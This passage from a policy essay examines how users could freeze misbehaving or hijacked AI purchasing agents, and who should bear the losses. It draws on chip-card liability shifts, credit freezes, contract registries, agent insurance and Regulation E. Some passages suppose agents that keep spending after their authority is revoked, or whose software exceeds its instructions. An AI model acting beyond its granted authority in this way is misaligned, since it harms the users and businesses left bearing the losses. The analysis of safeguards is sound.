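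Before a freeze, this is often the user, who chose the agent and can give it a spending cap and read the alerts. Afterwards, the main thing she can still do is phone every business the agent has dealt with. For the caterer, calling 300 businesses would take 25 hours, which would cost $500 if her time is worth $20 an hour. Three hundred automatic checks at a fifth of a cent each would cost 60 cents.

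How much a check is worth depends on how often it finds something. Suppose that users have revoked 1 in every 20,000 credentials that agents present, and that each revoked credential a shop accepts causes an average loss of $120:

**$120 ÷ 20,000 = $0.006**

If 20,000 checks prevent a $120 loss, each check is worth up to 0.6 cents. All figures in this calculation are illustrative, not measurements. At 0.2 cents a check, shops would spend $40 to prevent the loss. At 2 cents, they would spend $400, and it would be cheaper to let the loss happen.

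That break-even price assumes the check never errs. Suppose it catches only 90% of revoked credentials, preventing an average loss of $0.0054 per check. Suppose it also wrongly rejects 1 good order in 10,000, which costs the shop $15 in profit each time, or $0.0015 per check. The break-even price then falls to $0.0039 per check.

The same arithmetic gives a value threshold. If a check costs $0.002 and 1 credential in 20,000 is bad, checking is worth the cost only when the possible loss exceeds $40. But if orders under $40 were exempt, a frozen agent could buy twelve $39 items an hour for eight hours, spending $3,744. A better rule would require a check once an agent's unchecked orders at a shop reach $40 in total, although an agent could still spend a little at each of many shops.

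The argument is strongest for bank transfers, hotel nights and digital goods, where there is often nothing to send back. It's weaker for returnable goods such as the lamp, because the same check is worth only a tenth of a cent when the loss is $20.

### The chip-card shift

In October 2015, the American card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud in much the same way. If a criminal used a copy of a chip card at a shop without a chip terminal, the shop now bore the loss instead of the bank that issued the card. The bank still paid if both sides had adopted chips, or if neither had. EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* explains that the change wasn't a mandate. A shop could keep its old terminal without a penalty, but it might have to pay for the fraud.

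Most shops eventually switched to accepting chip cards. The number that accepted them rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to more than 3.7 million in 2019, according to PYMNTS. Fumiko Hayashi reported for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City that nearly 90% of in-person credit-card transactions used chips by 2022, up from less than 5% in 2015.

The effect on fraud is less clear. Visa (2019) said that chip cards had helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 87%. But Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, and remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. A chip makes a card hard to copy, but it doesn't stop a thief from typing a stolen number into a website. Online shopping was also growing, so the liability shift may not have caused the whole increase.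 Fraud per $100 of card payments barely changed, from 13.55 cents to 13.46.

Counterfeiters also found a way around the chip. Hayashi reports that counterfeit fraud on debit cards from networks such as Visa and Mastercard fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person payments in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents in 2021. She suspects the rise came from card skimming, in which criminals use a tampered reader to copy cards. They can then make a counterfeit with a deliberately damaged chip, so the terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead.

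If only orders with an agent credential require a revocation check, a hijacked agent will avoid the check by using a shared password or emailing the order, much as a thief can avoid a payment card's chip by using its magnetic stripe.

Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the liability shift, and expected this to ease as more of them installed chip readers. In 2021, merchants on debit networks of the Visa and Mastercard type still lost 7.9 cents per $100 of in-person payments, while the banks lost 4.3 cents. The card networks gave gas stations extra time because converting pumps was slow and expensive. They moved the deadline from October 2017 to October 2020, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*. A similar delay for small firms would be humane, but agents whose authority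 has been frozen could do more damage at those firms in the meantime.

The networks made this change through their own rules, without new legislation. They could add a rule on frozen agents the same way, though it would cover only card payments and not, say, a linen contract.

### The credit freeze

The closest thing Americans have to a freeze button is the credit freeze. It stops a credit bureau from showing a person's credit report to new lenders, which usually stops anyone from borrowing in that person's name. Under the U.S. Code, a bureau must place a freeze within one business day of a telephone or online request, and lift it within one hour of such a request. If the request comes by mail, the bureau has three business days to do either. Both services are free and require proof of identity.

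The freeze works even if the lender is careless, because the bureau withholds the report. However, insurers, landlords, employers and existing creditors can still see the report for certain purposes, and the consumer has to request a freeze from each bureau separately.

The same statute lets a consumer place a fraud alert with one call, because the bureau that receives it must pass it on to the other nationwide bureaus. Lenders can still see the report, but a lender that uses it can't open a new credit account unless it has reasonable procedures for confirming who is applying. An agent freeze should combine the alert's single call with the bureau's power to block.

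Few people use the credit freeze when it might help. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *ITRC DIG Works Data Breach Notice Research Findings Nov 18 2021* (2021), a survey of 1,050 American adults, found that only 3% had frozen their credit after a notice that a company had leaked their data, and 16% had done nothing. More than three-quarters knew about freezes, but fewer than a third had ever used one, and the center found confusion about the process, the cost and the effect on credit scores. Use may be rising, as ConsumerAffairs' *Consumers trying harder to avoid identity theft after crimes jumped* reported that more people said they were freezing their credit in 2024 than in 2023.

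*Does Experience Matter?* (2026), a Philadelphia Fed working paper on the Equifax data breach, found that fraud victims were more likely to freeze their credit than people who had only had a near miss. Those who froze their credit had fewer accounts and credit inquiries, but their credit scores didn't fall.

The 3% probably understates how many people would freeze a misbehaving agent, because an unwanted $900 charge is much more alarming than a letter about a data breach. But if few people used the freeze, the case for making shops check for revocations would be weaker. If shops encounter half as many revoked credentials, each check is worth $0.003 instead of $0.006.

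### A version that relies on contracts

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, would do much of this by agreement. It registers each agent and ties it to a legally responsible person. Every participating company runs a software checkpoint that compares each action an agent attempts against the agent's authority and blocks anything outside it.

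Suppose the caterer and the linen company had both joined. When the caterer revokes the agent's authority, a central system notifies the agent's checkpoint and those of its counterparties. The revocation also invalidates the credentials of any sub-agents. On Saturday, the linen company's checkpoint would refuse the agent's request to double the order. The registry records the revocation only afterwards, so nobody has to wait for a clerk or a database before refusing the agent. If the notice never reaches the linen company, the company can keep relying on the credential until it expires.

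The contract between the two sides would treat the recorded revocation as notice and allocate any loss that occurs before news of it arrives. The system records when the agent's authority ended and when the agent stopped, so both sides would know how long the gap was. If stopping the agent completely would be too costly, the contract can provide for narrowing its authority instead.

If the contract contains a notice period or a chance to remedy a breach, the system delays the revocation until that period ends. This suits large companies better than consumers. It protects a manufacturer from losing its supplier's ordering agent overnight, but a hijacked agent could empty a consumer's account during a week-long notice period.

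Blycha and colleagues accept that only legislation can make a registry entry bind outsiders. This is the main reason a contract can't replace a statute, since an outsider, such as a landlord the agent found that morning, hasn't signed anything. The design's effect on losses is unknown because the results of its simulations haven't been published yet.

### Insuring the loss, or changing Regulation E

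Another approach is to arrange compensation in advance and decide later who ignored the revocation. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which gives each task its own payment rules. If the user risks only the fee, as with a report or a set of slides, the fee stays in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent delivered. If the agent has to handle the user's money, an underwriter can insure it for a premium and require the company providing the service to put up collateral.

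In their example, a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The $2 fee goes into escrow, the user pays a 20-cent premium, and the company deposits $1. If the exchange goes wrong in a way the policy covers, the underwriter pays her loss up to the policy's limit. If she declines the premium, she must sign a statement accepting all the risk before the job can go ahead.

If the job is cancelled before the user's money is released, the company gets its collateral back, and the agreement determines whether the user gets her premium back. After the release, she needs a successful claim to recover money. A user who arranges the job through a personal AI assistant faces another risk, because the assistant and the underwriter can approve the release without her. If she freezes the assistant, she should make sure the underwriter knows.

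Hua and colleagues' 20 cents is 2% of the amount at risk. At that rate, insuring a $120 purchase would cost $2.40, or 400 times what a status check is worth in the earlier example. The gap suggests that insurance is an expensive substitute for a check, although both figures are invented and the insurance also covers many failures unrelated to revocation. Real premiums are hard to predict. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that the researchers see accurate pricing of agents' risks as the bottleneck.

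Insurance could make shops less careful, since the user gets her money back whether or not the shop checked. Giving the insurer the right to recover its payment from a shop that ignored a freeze would solve this. The two schemes would then work together, with the insurer paying the user quickly and pursuing its claim against the shop afterwards.

Calls to change Regulation E are vaguer. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster asked a banking lobbyist about payments that an agent wasn't authorized to make. She said that regulators and Congress should carefully consider the implications, but didn't propose any wording.

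A narrow amendment could treat a freeze as notice to the user's bank once the bank receives it from the freeze service. The bank would bear later losses on her personal account, as it generally does now if she phones the bank. A broad amendment could also make banks refund an agent's mistakes from before the freeze. Consumers would like that, but banks can't see what a user told her agent and would have even more reason to block agents. The narrow version seems clearly better, partly because it requires the bank to act only on what it knows.

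| Approach | Who pays if a counterparty deals with a frozen agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Liability shift | The counterparty that didn't check | Agents that use the customer's password undetected |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | Whoever the contract names | Everyone who hasn't signed |
| Agentic Risk Standard | The underwriter, up to a limit, if the policy covers it | Users who decline the premium |
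| Narrow change to Regulation E | The bank, once it has the freeze | Business accounts and contracts |

### Objections and replies

Shops will worry about buyers who freeze an agent to get out of a purchase. Suppose the agent books a $600 flight at 9:10, the fare drops to $450 by 9:20, and the user freezes the agent and blames it for the purchase. The rule doesn't help her, because the airline accepted the booking before the freeze and can prove it. A dishonest user could also freeze her agent but let it keep ordering from shops that don't check whether it is frozen, then accept the good deals and disown the other orders. The service should therefore tell the provider to halt the program, and a user who keeps the goods should have to pay for them. Some false claims will still succeed. Customers already report their own card purchases as fraud, and Gerdes and colleagues note that establishing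 the truth is often "prohibitively costly".

A competitor could also misuse a freeze, for example by freezing the caterer's agent on the morning of a wedding. Credit bureaus address this by requiring proof of identity and lifting freezes within an hour, but they have up to a business day to place one, which is far too slow for an agent. An agent freeze should start within seconds on fairly light proof, expire after a day or two unless the user confirms it, and require stronger proof to lift early. Lifting needs stronger proof because a wrongful freeze delays some orders, which the caterer can still place herself, while a wrongful lift lets a hijacked agent resume acting. For the same reason, the agent must never hold the credential that lifts its own freeze.

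The cost to small merchants is a more serious problem than the price of each check suggests. If a florist pays $500 to connect her shop to the freeze service and takes 200 agent orders a year, the checks save her $1.20 a year at the earlier rate, so she would need more than 400 years to recover her money. A payment processor that spends $500,000 on the same connection and handles 200 million agent orders a year pays a quarter of a cent per order in the first year. Processors and shopping platforms should therefore be responsible for checking the orders that pass through them. The florist would then need to check only orders that agents send her by another route, such as email, and a threshold could excuse her from checking small ones.

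Live checks would let the freeze service track where the user's agent shops, and a year of them could reveal her medicines, her religion and her debts. Downloaded status lists avoid most of this. Liu and colleagues go further and require that a counterparty be able to use signed evidence it already holds to tell which agents have lost authority, without asking anyone. But saved evidence goes out of date, so more privacy means a longer grace period. For most purchases, the extra few minutes seem acceptable. For large bank transfers, a live query is less troubling because the bank already knows about the payment.

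In an ordinary outage of the service, it is sensible for shops to accept small orders based on the last saved record. Suppose the service fails for an hour in which agents place 100,000 orders. At the illustrative rate, five of these come from revoked agents and cause losses of $600. If shops refuse all 100,000 orders and 1% of the buyers never return, the shops lose $10,000, at $10 of profit per lost buyer. Large or irreversible payments should wait, because an attacker who controls a group of agents may cause the outage on purpose, and then far more than five orders will be bad. Blycha and colleagues leave open how their checkpoints should behave when they lose contact with the central system.

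The best objection is that the law should charge losses to the agent provider instead. The provider usually hears about a freeze first and can stop its own program without the help of many shops. Once it has heard, it can plainly prevent further losses caused by its servers, such as the household agent's $350 transfer, at the lowest cost. A New York enforcement attorney has suggested that providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, which would also cover losses before any freeze.

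But a provider can't stop a thief who has copied the agent's credential, or a sub-agent that another company runs. The provider may be a small foreign firm with no money, or there may be no provider. A shop's check works in all these cases, provided the freeze covers the credential. The law could therefore make both the provider and the shop liable. If a provider's program places an order after the freeze and the shop doesn't check, the shop would refund the user at once and recover the money from the provider. The user, who has the least information about what went wrong, wouldn't have to work out which of them to sue. A provider that had to keep collateral, as in the Agentic Risk Standard, would find it harder to avoid repaying the shop.
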